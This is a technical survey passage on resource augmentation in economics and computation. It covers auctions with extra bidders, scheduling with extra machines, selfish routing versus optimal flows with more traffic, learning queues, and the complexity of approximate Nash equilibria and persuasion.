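Bulow and Klemperer also covered a seller with m identical units and n ≥ m buyers who want one each. With m extra buyers, a VCG auction, in which each winner pays the highest losing bid, earns at least as much as the optimal auction with the original n. Babaioff, Feng and Luo (2026), in *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions*, give an example where fewer than m extra buyers are not enough. There are ten units and ten buyers, and each buyer's value exceeds v with probability 1/(v + 1), up to a cap of 29. The optimal seller charges everyone 29 and, on average, sells a third of a unit and earns 9.67. With nine extra buyers, the VCG auction sells all ten units at low prices and earns about 9 on average.

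This example depends on very rare, very high values. A monotone hazard rate, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises, rules out such long tails. Under this condition, Babaioff and colleagues found that about 0.4447n extra buyers are enough when there are as many units as buyers, compared with n for regular distributions. With half as many units as buyers, a large market needs only 4.35 per cent more buyers to reach 99.99 per cent of the optimum, while the figure for regular distributions is 50 per cent.

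The seller can also hold back some units, as the optimal seller does. In a large market with equal numbers of units and buyers, an ordinary VCG auction needs 80 per cent more buyers to secure 80 per cent of the optimal revenue for regular distributions. If the seller caps the number of units in advance, she needs only 60 per cent more buyers. The cap depends only on the size of the market and the revenue target, so she still needs no information about F. The cap's advantage vanishes as the target approaches the optimal revenue.

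### Extra machines with private running times

Similar questions arise in scheduling, where the goal is to finish a set of jobs early. Suppose each machine has a separate owner, and only the owner knows how long each job would take on it. The MinWork mechanism gives each job to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays the owners so that honesty is their best strategy. It can overload a machine that is slightly faster at every job. With m machines, the last job can finish up to m times as late as necessary, and no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better worst-case ratio.

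Mu'alem (2026), in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling*, adds machines by taking r independent draws of all m machines' running times, for a total of mr machines. The expected finishing time of MinWork is then at most

1 + Δ(m − 1) / (2r)

times the expected optimum for the original m machines. That optimum belongs to a planner who knows all the running times. The parameter Δ bounds how often two jobs end up on the same machine: for any pair, the probability is at most Δ/(mr).

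If ten jobs each need almost exactly an hour on any of ten machines, MinWork sends each job to whichever machine is fastest for it, even by a moment, so some machine almost certainly gets two or more. With 450 machines, the chance that any two of the jobs land on the same machine is at most 10 per cent. Here Δ = 1, and the bound falls from 5.5 with the original machines to 1.1. Mu'alem proved that the number of draws required for a factor of 1 + ε, which is of order m/ε, cannot be improved in general. The 10 per cent guarantee in this example uses 45 times as many machines, a large increase compared with the single extra bidder needed for an exact guarantee.

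### When recruiting is realistic

Bulow and Klemperer concluded from their theorem that sellers should usually put effort into finding more bidders instead of refining the sale. One of their examples is the 1993 sale of Paramount, which agreed to a deal with Viacom although it knew that QVC was interested. The terms included a $100 million fee if another buyer won, and the boards argued that shutting out rivals had secured a higher price. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, a decision that Bulow and Klemperer's analysis supports.

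The theorem assumes that the extra bidder is serious, meaning that she values the item at least as much as the seller does. In the uniform example with one original bidder, recruiting someone beats setting the best price only if she is serious with probability at least 3/4. The benefit shrinks as the auction grows. For a company worth between nothing and £1 million to each bidder, adding a second bidder earns the seller about £83,000 more than setting the best price for one. Adding an eleventh earns only about £15,000 more than the optimal auction with ten, which may not cover the cost of finding her. But with ten bidders, learning the distribution and setting the best reserve adds less than £100.

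Preparing a bid can also be expensive, which may keep potential bidders away. Bulow and Klemperer's *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (2009) compares a simultaneous auction with a process in which buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process is more efficient, but early buyers can deter later ones with high opening bids, so the auction usually earns more for the seller. Roberts and Sweeting's *When Should Sellers Use Auctions?* (2013) reaches a different conclusion for cases where buyers with higher values are more likely to enter. Using parameters estimated from US timber auctions, it finds that a simple sequential process can leave both the seller and the buyers significantly better off. The 1996 theorem takes the number of bidders as given, so determining which format attracts enough serious bidders requires empirical evidence.

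### Unequal bidders and irregular values

An extra bidder may be useless if bidders' values come from different distributions. If one collector values a painting at about £1 million and everyone else values it at less than £1, a second-price auction earns less than £1, however many more low-value bidders join. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2009 that adding a duplicate of every bidder, with a new value drawn from that bidder's distribution, guarantees at least half the optimal revenue if the distributions are regular. They also gave a two-bidder example in which the auction with duplicates earns only three quarters of the optimal revenue.

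Fu, Liaw and Randhawa (2019) showed in *The Vickrey Auction with a Single Duplicate Bidder Approximates the Optimal Revenue* that duplicating one well-chosen bidder guarantees at least a tenth of the optimal revenue. The seller needs some information to choose that bidder, such as each bidder's approximate median value or one sample from each bidder's value distribution. But as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, a seller with those samples could use the highest as a reserve price, which guarantees a quarter of the optimal revenue without an extra bidder.

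Without regularity, no fixed number of extra bidders is enough, even when all distributions are identical. Beyhaghi and Weinberg give an example in which each bidder's value is p with probability 1/p and otherwise 0. If p is £1 million, a seller with one bidder should charge £1 million, which earns £1 on average. A second-price auction earns money only when at least two bidders have the high value, so it needs about 1,400 bidders to earn the same average. The number needed grows with p.

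Recruiting from the right groups can solve this problem. *Vickrey Auctions for Irregular Distributions* (Sivan and Syrgkanis, 2013) treats an irregular population as a mixture of regular groups and proves that adding one bidder from each group earns at least half the optimal revenue. In the example, the groups are the people who would pay £1 million and those who would pay nothing. Adding one bidder from each earns the full £1, because the item then sells for £1 million whenever the original bidder's value is that high. But the seller must be able to tell the groups apart before the auction.

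A different failure occurs when a bidder's values for two items are correlated. The optimal menu of lotteries can then earn unboundedly more than selling the items separately. Eden and colleagues note that for some such distributions, a VCG auction with any finite number of bidders earns less than the optimal auction earns from one bidder.

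## Selfish routing against an optimum with more traffic, from 2000

Even a planner with full information and unlimited computing time usually cannot choose each driver's route through a road network. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) measured the loss from this lack of coordination, much as competitive ratios measure the loss from lacking information. Their main theorem, first presented in 2000, compares the routes selfish drivers choose with the best routes for a larger amount of traffic.

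In the model, traffic travels at rate r from a start to a destination through a network of one-way links. Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When link e carries x units of traffic, each driver on it spends time c_e(x) there. The functions c_e are continuous, never negative, and never fall as traffic grows. A flow assigns the traffic to paths, and flows are compared by the total travel time of all drivers.

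In an equilibrium flow, every driver uses a path that is as fast as any other, given where the rest of the traffic goes. All the paths in use therefore take the same time L, and the flow costs rL. An optimal flow has the lowest possible cost, and the price of anarchy is the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria of a network have the same cost, so the ratio is the same for every equilibrium.

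### A shortcut that everyone takes

Suppose two parallel links lead to the destination. The upper link always takes 1 hour, and the lower one takes x^d hours when it carries x units of traffic. With 1 unit of traffic in total, the lower link never takes longer than the upper one, so all drivers use it. It then takes 1 hour, so the total travel time at equilibrium is 1.

An optimal flow diverts some drivers to the upper link so the rest can travel quickly. For d = 9, it leaves about 0.774 units on the lower link, where the trip takes a tenth of an hour. The total travel time is 0.774 × 0.1 + 0.226 × 1, or about 0.303. Selfish drivers would not keep to this arrangement, because anyone on the upper link could save 54 minutes by switching.

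| d | Equilibrium cost, rate 1 | Optimal cost, rate 1 | Price of anarchy | Optimal cost, rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.33 | 1.750 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.303 | 3.30 | 1.303 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.055 | 18.3 | 1.055 |

The price of anarchy grows without limit as d increases. (If all costs are linear functions of traffic, it is at most 4/3 in every network, as Roughgarden and Tardos also proved.) But the optimum loses its advantage when it has to route twice as much traffic. The lower link can carry only about one unit at low cost, so the second unit has to take the upper link, and the optimum at rate 2 has a higher total cost than the equilibrium at rate 1.

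### The theorem and its proof

Let N(r) be the cost of an equilibrium flow at rate r, and OPT(r) the cost of an optimal flow. For every network, every rate r and every δ > 0,

N(r) ≤ (1/δ) · OPT((1 + δ)r).

With δ = 1, the total latency at equilibrium is at most that of an optimal flow with twice the traffic. With δ = 0.1, it is at most ten times that of an optimal flow with 10 per cent more traffic. The factor 1/δ cannot be lowered, because in the two-link network the optimal total latency at rate 1 + δ approaches δ as d grows.

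On parallel links, the result follows from counting traffic. Let f be the equilibrium flow at rate r and f* the optimal flow at rate (1 + δ)r. Call a link busier if f* puts at least as much traffic on it as f does, and quieter otherwise. The travel time on every link is at least L at equilibrium, so it is also at least L on every busier link under f*. Each quieter link carries less traffic under f* than under f, and f has only r units in total, so the quieter links carry at most r units under f*. At least δr units of f* therefore use busier links, and this traffic alone costs at least δrL, which is δ times the cost of f.

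In a general network, one path can contain both busier and quieter links. The proof therefore replaces each cost function by

c̄_e(x) = max{c_e(x), c_e(f_e)},

where f_e is the traffic on link e at equilibrium. With these modified costs, no link is ever faster than it was at equilibrium, even when it is empty. Two estimates complete the argument:

- Every path takes at least L at the modified costs. Since f* routes (1 + δ)r units, its modified cost is at least (1 + δ)rL.
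- The modification adds at most rL to the cost of f*. It changes nothing on busier links. On a quieter link, it adds at most c_e(f_e) for each of fewer than f_e units, and the sum of c_e(f_e) · f_e over all links is the cost of f.

The true cost of f* is therefore at least (1 + δ)rL − rL = δrL. In the two-link network with d = 9, the modification makes the lower link take an hour. This raises the optimal cost at rate 2 from 1.303 to 2, an increase of 0.697, which is within the proof's bound of 1. The same argument works for several pairs of starts and destinations, each with its own L.

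### Faster links and doubled capacities

The theorem can also be stated as a comparison between two networks with the same traffic. If every cost function c_e(x) is replaced by c_e(x/2)/2, so that each link carries twice the traffic in half the time, the equilibrium in the faster network costs no more than the optimum in the original one.

To see this, take an equilibrium of the original network at rate r/2 and double the traffic on every path. In the faster network, every link takes half as long as before, so the fastest paths remain the fastest and the doubled flow is an equilibrium at rate r. Twice as many drivers each spend half as long, so the total travel time is still N(r/2). By the theorem with δ = 1, this is at most OPT(r). The same steps show that, for any s > 1, if links are s times as fast, the equilibrium's total travel time is at most 1/(s − 1) times the original optimum.

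In a common model of a data link with random arrivals, the average delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity. The faster version of this function is

1/(2(u − x/2)) = 1/(2u − x),

the delay of a link with capacity 2u. Roughgarden summarizes this as a design rule: to outperform optimal routing, double the capacity of every link.

Suppose a link handles 10 packets per second and an alternative route always takes 1 second. If 9 packets arrive per second, selfish routing sends them all over the link, with an average delay of 1/(10 − 9) = 1 second. Optimal routing would reduce the average delay to 0.48 seconds by diverting about 2 packets per second. Doubling the link's capacity instead would reduce the delay to 1/(20 − 9), or 0.09 seconds, without any control over routes.

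The rule can fail when part of the delay is fixed, such as the time a signal needs to travel along a cable. If 19 packets arrive per second in the example, selfish routing fills even the doubled link until its delay reaches 1 second, so every packet takes 1 second. Optimal routing with the original capacity averages 0.75 seconds. The theorem does not rule this out because its faster network also halves the delay on the alternative route, which extra capacity cannot do.

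Extra resources can even make an equilibrium worse, though they cannot make an optimum worse. In an example by Dietrich Braess, one unit of traffic divides equally between two routes. Each route has one link that takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic and another that always takes 1 hour, so the trip takes 1.5 hours. If a new link that takes no time connects the routes in the middle, every driver takes both of the x-hour links, and the trip lengthens to 2 hours. Making every link twice as fast cannot increase total travel time, because the new equilibrium's total is no more than the old optimum's, which is no more than the old equilibrium's.

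### Quality without a gain in computation

The theorem is about the quality of an equilibrium. Finding one in this model was already easy, in contrast to the Nash equilibria of general games. Beckmann and his co-authors showed that the equilibrium flows are exactly those that minimize

Σ_e ∫₀^{f_e} c_e(t) dt,

the sum over all links of the area under the cost curve up to the link's traffic. Moving a little traffic from one path to another changes this sum by the difference between their travel times. At the minimum, no driver can therefore switch to a faster path. The sum is convex, because costs never fall as traffic grows, so standard optimization methods can find the minimum.

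An optimal flow is as easy to compute as an equilibrium if x · c_e(x) is convex for every link, because it is then an equilibrium for the modified costs c_e(x) + x · c_e′(x). The extra term is the delay that one more driver causes to everyone else on the link. A planner could compute the optimal flow and charge each driver a toll equal to that term. Doubling the capacity replaces this control over the drivers and does not make a hard computational problem easier.

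Closing some roads may improve the equilibrium, as Braess's paradox shows, but Roughgarden proved that choosing which to close is NP-hard, even approximately. Though the augmentation theorem does not help find the best choice, it guarantees that making every link twice as fast does at least as well as any choice of closures, because total travel time after any closure is still at least the original optimum.

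### Most traffic rates are harmless

The doubled-traffic form of the theorem bounds the ordinary price of anarchy. Since N(r/2) ≤ OPT(r), the price of anarchy at rate r is at most N(r)/N(r/2), the factor by which the equilibrium cost grows when traffic doubles from r/2 to r. *Genericity and congestion control in selfish routing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a much better bound for most rates between r/2 and r, on the order of the logarithm of this factor.

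The reasoning resembles Young's argument about cache sizes. The theorem with δ = 1/50 bounds the equilibrium cost at any rate by 50 times the optimal cost at a rate 2 per cent higher. If the equilibrium cost at most doubles over those 2 per cent, the price of anarchy at the higher rate is at most 100. If the equilibrium cost grows 1,024-fold between r/2 and r, which equals ten doublings, it can more than double over a 2 per cent increase at fewer than half of the rates in that range.

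In the two-link network with d = 9, doubling the traffic from 0.5 to 1 raises the equilibrium cost by exactly this factor, 2¹⁰. Both bounds are very loose for this network, since its price of anarchy never exceeds 3.3 and is close to 1 for most traffic rates.

| Traffic rate | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.203 | 1.72 |
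| 1 | 1 | 0.303 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.303 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.303 | 1.07 |

In light traffic, everyone can use the lower link without delaying others much. In heavy traffic, most drivers have to take the upper link even in an optimal flow. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) reviews studies of real road networks that show a similar pattern. As traffic grows, the price of anarchy fluctuates with sharp spikes, stays far below the worst-case bounds, and returns to 1 when the roads are very busy. For linear costs, Wang and colleagues proved that, over any region of demands where the same routes are in use, the price of anarchy is highest on the region's boundary. The peak in the table is also at such a boundary, rate 1, where selfish drivers start to need the upper link.

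Neither pattern holds in every network. *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-link network with smooth, convex costs in which the price of anarchy stays a fixed distance above 1 at every traffic rate. Friedman's logarithmic bound cannot be improved to a constant, because for any K, some network of parallel links has a price of anarchy of at least K at every rate between r/2 and r. Roughgarden sets this result as an exercise.

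### A proof by duality

Every linear program that minimizes a quantity has a companion program, its dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on that quantity. Nguyen (2017) used this in *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* to give another proof of the theorem. He divided the traffic into tiny equal units, wrote optimal routing as a linear program, and constructed a dual solution from the equilibrium travel times.

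The amount of traffic appears only in the objective of the dual. The solution therefore remains feasible when the traffic grows by a factor 1 + δ, and its value becomes the sum over all links of

(1 + δ) · f_e · c_e(f_e) + v_e · c_e(v_e) − v_e · c_e(f_e),

where v_e is the amount of traffic that makes this expression smallest. If v_e is at least f_e, the last two terms together are not negative, because c_e(v_e) is at least c_e(f_e). If v_e is smaller, they are at least −f_e · c_e(f_e). In both cases the expression is at least δ · f_e · c_e(f_e), and adding up the links gives δ times the equilibrium cost.

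The second proof uses the same inequality for each link as the argument with modified costs, but it applies to all games in which many small players choose sets of shared resources, even if those sets are not paths. It also covers coarse correlated equilibria, in which players' choices may be correlated and no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. This adds little here because, as Nguyen notes, all such equilibria have the same cost in these games.

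### A few large users

If a few large users each control part of the traffic and can split it over several paths, the theorem still holds for δ = 1, provided x · c_e(x) is convex for every link. The theorem fails if each user must send all of its traffic along one path.

Roughgarden and Tardos show this with a network in the shape of Braess's example and two users with one unit of traffic each. With one choice of numbers, each of the two congestible links takes 1/(2.01 − x) hours when it carries x units of traffic, and a direct link takes 100 hours. At one equilibrium, the first user takes both congestible links and the second takes the direct link. The second user has no reason to switch, because every other path includes a congestible link, which would take 100 hours with a second unit on it. At the optimum, each user takes one congestible link, and the total travel time is about 4 hours.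 A larger version of the network can carry any number of users with a lower total travel time than this two-user equilibrium.

The example works because one user's switch changes a link's travel time drastically. If a switch multiplies the travel time on any link by at most α, where α is below 2, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most α/(2 − α) times the optimum for twice the traffic, or about 1.22 times for α = 1.1.

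### Queues that learn

A factor of 2 also appears in a later queuing model. In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), packets arrive at several queues at random, and each queue repeatedly chooses a server for its next packet. A server attempts only the oldest packet it receives, and packets it does not clear stay in their queues. Each queue learns from experience to have no regret, meaning that over a long period it clears almost as many packets as it would have by always choosing the best single server. The queue lengths then stay bounded if a central coordinator could keep them bounded with every server at half its speed.

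No-regret learning alone cannot guarantee much more. Suppose one server clears 1 packet per time step, 99 others clear 0.01 each on average, and 100 queues all use the fast server. Each queue clears about 0.01 packets per step, the same as at a slow server, so none has any regret. If 0.0101 packets arrive at each queue per step, all the queues keep growing, although the servers' total capacity is almost twice the arrivals. According to *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (2021), a coordinator needs a capacity ratio just above 1, while selfish learners need one above 2.

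More patient queues need less capacity. A queue that sometimes uses a slower server may have regret in the short run but do better in the long run. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020) proves that a factor of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, is enough if each queue chooses a fixed strategy based on its long-run performance. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (2025) extends the question to servers that can hold a few packets for later, as many network devices do.

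### Drivers who tolerate a small delay

Drivers may not notice or mind that another route is slightly faster. If every driver accepts a path that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one, the resulting flow is an ε-approximate equilibrium in a relative sense. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that for ε below 1, the total travel time of such a flow is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times that of an optimal flow with twice the traffic, and that this factor is the best possible.

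Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, instead compare these flows with an exact equilibrium of the same network at the same traffic rate. One of their examples has ten stages in a row, each with a link that takes x hours and another that takes 1 hour. At the exact equilibrium, one unit of traffic uses the x-hour link in every stage, and the trip takes 10 hours. A navigation app could instead send each driver over the 1-hour link in one stage, with a tenth of the drivers assigned to each stage. The trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The fastest path takes 9 hours, so a tolerance of about 1 per cent reduces everyone's travel time by 9 per cent.

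The same tolerance can also raise the total cost. Cheng and Jiang found that if costs are polynomials of degree d, the total can rise or fall by a fraction of up to about √(dε) when ε is small. With linear costs, a tolerance of 1 per cent can therefore change the total by roughly 10 per cent in either direction. In networks built only by joining parts end to end or side by side, such as the ten stages, the total can rise by at most a fraction ε, but in networks like Braess's an increase of order √ε is possible even when no path has more than three links.

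## Nash equilibria with slack in the incentive constraints, from 2003

Drivers who tolerate a small delay can change the total cost of traffic, but their tolerance is not needed to compute an equilibrium, since an exact one is already easy to find. For general two-player games no polynomial-time method is known, and there the players' tolerance can serve as the extra resource. It loosens the incentive constraints, one for each action a player could switch to, so an algorithm may return an ε-approximate equilibrium. The comparator is still the best exact equilibrium, meaning the one with the highest total payoff. (The smooth equilibria of Daskalakis and colleagues restrict the deviations instead.)

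Slack can greatly change the outcome. Suppose two firms each earn 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.05 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 0.95 and the other earns nothing. Mutual defection is the only exact equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium with 18 times the payoff. The difficulty of the algorithm's task therefore depends on which equilibrium's payoff it has to match. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) uses the payoff of the best ε-approximate equilibrium, here 0.9, so the algorithm and the benchmark have the same slack. Resource augmentation uses the payoff of the best exact equilibrium, here 0.05, which is easier to match.

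### Sampling from an equilibrium

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that very simple equilibrium strategies exist if the incentive constraints have a little slack. Suppose Alice and Bob have n actions each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For any exact equilibrium, any ε > 0 and any k ≥ 12 ln n / ε², there is a list of k actions for each player, possibly with repeats, such that the players form an ε-approximate equilibrium by choosing uniformly from their lists. Each player's payoff is then within ε of her payoff in the exact equilibrium.

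Roughgarden gives a short version of the proof. Let (x, y) be the exact equilibrium and v Alice's payoff in it. Draw k actions at random from x for Alice's list and k from y for Bob's.

Against Bob's list, the payoff of any one of Alice's actions is an average of k independent draws, whose mean is the action's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same holds for Bob's actions. The probability that any of the 2n actions is off by more than ε/2 is therefore at most

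4n · e^(−kε²/2),

which is 4/n⁵ for k = 12 ln n / ε². This is below 1, so some pair of lists has no such error.

In that pair, Alice's list contains only actions she plays in the exact equilibrium. Each of them earns exactly v against y, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones. Against Bob's list, each earns at least v − ε/2, and no action earns more than v + ε/2. Alice can therefore gain at most ε by switching, and her payoff is within ε/2 of v. The same argument applies to Bob.

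Drawing these lists requires knowing the equilibrium, so the algorithm instead tries every pair of lists of length k, tests each pair against all 2n single actions, and keeps the passing pair with the highest total payoff. This takes n^(O(log n / ε²)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial for fixed ε. The argument applies to every exact equilibrium, including the one with the highest total payoff, so the algorithm also comes close to that payoff. Finding an exact equilibrium that achieves it is NP-hard.

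The logarithm comes from the incentive constraints, which require that none of the n actions look attractive by accident. Lipton and colleagues show that if the players only want the equilibrium payoffs and can bind themselves by a treaty, lists of length 5/ε² are enough however many actions there are, or 500 for ε = 0.1.

The method also works for a fixed number of players, though in the original proof the length of the lists grows with the square of that number. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* reduces this to logarithmic growth.

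### A thousand actions

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives k = 8,290. The lists are longer than the set of actions they draw on, so the strategies may use every action. The algorithm would have to test about 10^2,750 pairs of lists.

An exact method has fewer candidates to check. It guesses which actions each player uses, for which there are about 10^602 possibilities, and finds the probabilities by linear programming. The proof above needs only k > 2 ln(4n)/ε², or 1,659 draws, but that still leaves about 10^1,525 pairs of lists. With the original formula, the lists are shorter than the set of actions once there are more than about 11,200 actions, and enumerating them involves fewer candidates than the exact method once there are more than about 44,000. Neither method is practical at any of these sizes. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, and it has mainly been used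 to set an upper limit on how hard the problem can be.

A tolerance of ε = 0.1 is fairly large, since it is a tenth of the whole range of payoffs. In a game with payoffs from £0 to £1 million, a player might be giving up £100,000.

### Finding any approximate equilibrium

Nobody expects the problem to be NP-hard or PPAD-hard for constant ε, because its quasi-polynomial algorithm would then yield one for every problem in the corresponding class. Many researchers hoped for a polynomial algorithm, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) conjectured that one exists for every fixed ε.

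For large ε, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Pick any action i for Alice, let j be Bob's best response to i, and let h be Alice's best response to j. If Bob plays j and Alice tosses a coin between i and h, neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies, because each is playing a best response at least half the time. *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, points out that beating 1/2 in some games requires strategies with more than about log n actions. Their polynomial-time algorithm reaches about 0.38, and by 2014 the best known value was 0.3393.

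Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave strong evidence that this progress must stop at some ε above zero. For some constant ε > 0, finding any ε-approximate equilibrium takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), which almost matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. The result assumes that the model problem for PPAD, finding another endpoint in an exponentially large network of arrows, takes nearly exponential time in the size of the program that describes the network. Rubinstein calls this assumption the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

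The proof turns the network into a continuous function f that maps a high-dimensional cube to itself. Such a function always has a fixed point, meaning a point it maps to itself, and here the fixed points lie near the endpoints of paths. Alice and Bob then each choose a point of the cube. Alice's payoff is higher the closer her point is to Bob's, and Bob's is higher the closer his point is to f of Alice's. Neither can do better by switching points only if they have found a fixed point.

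For this to work with constant ε, even a rough fixed point has to reveal an endpoint, so Rubinstein uses an error-correcting code to place the points along each path far apart. The payoffs must also depend on only a small part of each player's choice, or the game would be too large. A network problem of size m becomes a game with roughly N = 2^√m actions. If the network problem takes time 2^m, the game takes time N^(log N), because N^(log N) = 2^(√m · √m) = 2^m.

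Another barrier needs no unproven assumption. Suppose Alice knows only her own payoffs and Bob only his. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that for small constant ε, Alice and Bob must exchange at least n^c bits to find an approximate equilibrium, for some constant c > 0. In zero-sum games, a simple learning rule finds one in about log n / ε² rounds of play, but no rule by which each player responds to her own payoffs and to past play can be that fast in every game. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* also gives lower bounds for finding any equilibrium, but only for algorithms based on one family of convex relaxations.

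### Matching the best equilibrium

Hazan and Krauthgamer, in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, had earlier given evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm that also matches the best payoff. They reduced the problem of finding a clique planted in a random graph to the problem of finding such an equilibrium. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. If a graph has about a million vertices and each pair is joined with probability 1/2, its largest clique has about 40 members. If a clique of 100 vertices is then planted in the graph, trying all groups of about 60 vertices would find it, but this method takes quasi-polynomial time in general. The known polynomial-time methods need a planted clique of about 1,000 vertices, the square root of the number of vertices in the graph.

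In the corresponding game, each player names a vertex, and both earn 1 if the two vertices are equal or joined. If both players choose uniformly from the planted clique, they earn 1 each, the highest average possible. But they would also earn 1 each by always naming the same vertex, which reveals nothing about the clique. Hazan and Krauthgamer therefore add many actions, each of which lets a player take 12 from an opponent who names a vertex in a random sixteenth of the graph, and nothing otherwise. Such an action earns about 3/4 against an opponent who spreads their choices over a large clique, which is less than the 1 the player already earns, but if the opponent names only a few vertices, some extra action earns 12 every time. In an approximate equilibrium with a high payoff, the players must therefore spread their choices over many well-connected vertices, from which an algorithm can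 recover the clique.

They proved this for a very small ε, and their constants turn a graph with n vertices into a game with n^802 actions. That is still polynomial, but the result is uninformative about games of practical size. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) extends the hardness to every ε below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, a simple algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of optimal value.

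Hardness results based on random graphs are weak evidence, because even very hard problems are often easy on random inputs. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) instead uses 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a game with 2^Õ(√n) actions, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If the formula is satisfiable, some exact equilibrium has an average payoff of 1. If it isn't, every ε-approximate equilibrium has an average payoff below a fixed constant smaller than 1.

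The square root comes from the birthday paradox. The construction builds on a test in which a referee asks two partners, who cannot communicate, to assign values to variables and then checks their answers against each other. If there are 10,000 variables and each partner is asked about only one, the two variables will almost never appear in the same constraint. If each partner is asked about a random group of a few hundred, some constraint almost certainly links the two groups. An action in the game must specify answers for a whole group, so the number of actions is exponential in about √n instead of n.

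### The assumptions after October 2026

Braverman and colleagues proved a lower bound of n^Ω̃(log n) for matching the best equilibrium, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH). ETH was refuted in October 2026, so the bound has lost its stated basis. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler proof of the refutation.

The refutation does not affect the reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would still solve 3SAT in time 2^Õ(√n), and the new satisfiability algorithm behind the refutation is much slower than that. For a million variables, √n is 1,000, while n log log n / √log n, which governs the new running time, is still close to a million, ignoring constant factors. Assuming that 3SAT takes longer than 2^Õ(√n) is enough to rule out a polynomial algorithm for the game. The stronger lower bound of n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) follows if 3SAT takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))),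 which is consistent with the new algorithm. These assumptions are weaker than the old one, but confidence in them has almost certainly fallen, because the old one was also widely relied on and was still refuted.

Rubinstein's hypothesis survives for a similar reason. One can write the search for an endpoint as a formula about as long as the program that describes the network, so the new satisfiability algorithm solves that problem in time 2^(O(m log log m / √log m)) for a program of size m. This would refute a hypothesis of strictly exponential time, but Rubinstein's version allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the improvement is smaller than that. In 2016 he considered a refutation unlikely because algorithms that only run the program, without looking inside it, need exponential time. That argument is now weaker, because the new algorithm is not restricted in this way.

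Under the planted clique conjecture, no algorithm is significantly faster than the quasi-polynomial search. The conjecture concerns random graphs and does not depend on the exponential-time hypothesis. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) still relies on it for new hardness results about equilibria with high total payoff. However, some of the surrounding evidence is gone. According to the blog Computational Complexity, the exponential-time hypothesis implied that finding a clique of size k in an arbitrary graph with n vertices takes time n raised to a power proportional to k, a bound that now has no proof.

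### Persuasion

Slack does give polynomial-time algorithms when a single designer chooses the incentives, as in persuasion problems. Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3. Before learning whether it is good, the seller commits to a rule for when to recommend buying it, and wants to sell as often as possible. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The best rule recommends every good product and three sevenths of the bad ones. A recommended product is then good with probability 1/2, so the buyer is just willing to follow the advice, and the seller makes a sale 60 per cent of the time.

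The best rule is the solution of a linear program with a variable for each combination of state and recommendation. With 50 products that can each be good or bad, there are 2⁵⁰ states. Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu proved in 2016 that computing the seller's best payoff exactly can be at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, even if the products are independent. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within ε of the best exact rule, provided the buyer follows any recommendation that is at most ε worse for her than her best choice.

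Once the seller knows the true state, the algorithm draws a moderate number of other states from the same distribution and inserts the true one among them at a random position. It solves the linear program for this list, with slack ε in the incentive constraints, and makes the recommendation the solution prescribes for the true state. Each state on the list is equally likely to be the true one, so incentive constraints that hold on the list also hold for the buyer on average.

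The slack lets the algorithm compete with the best exact rule, which satisfies the constraints over all states but may violate them slightly on a random list. Suppose the buyer usually loses a billionth of a unit by buying, but gains a whole unit in one state out of a hundred million. Her average gain is positive, so the seller can always recommend buying. A list of a million states will probably not include the rare one, and on such a list the exact constraints forbid every sale. A slack of one billionth permits them all. Dughmi and Xu proved that an algorithm that can only draw samples needs slack. In the example, it could not distinguish this market from one in which the rare state never occurs and the buyer should always refuse.

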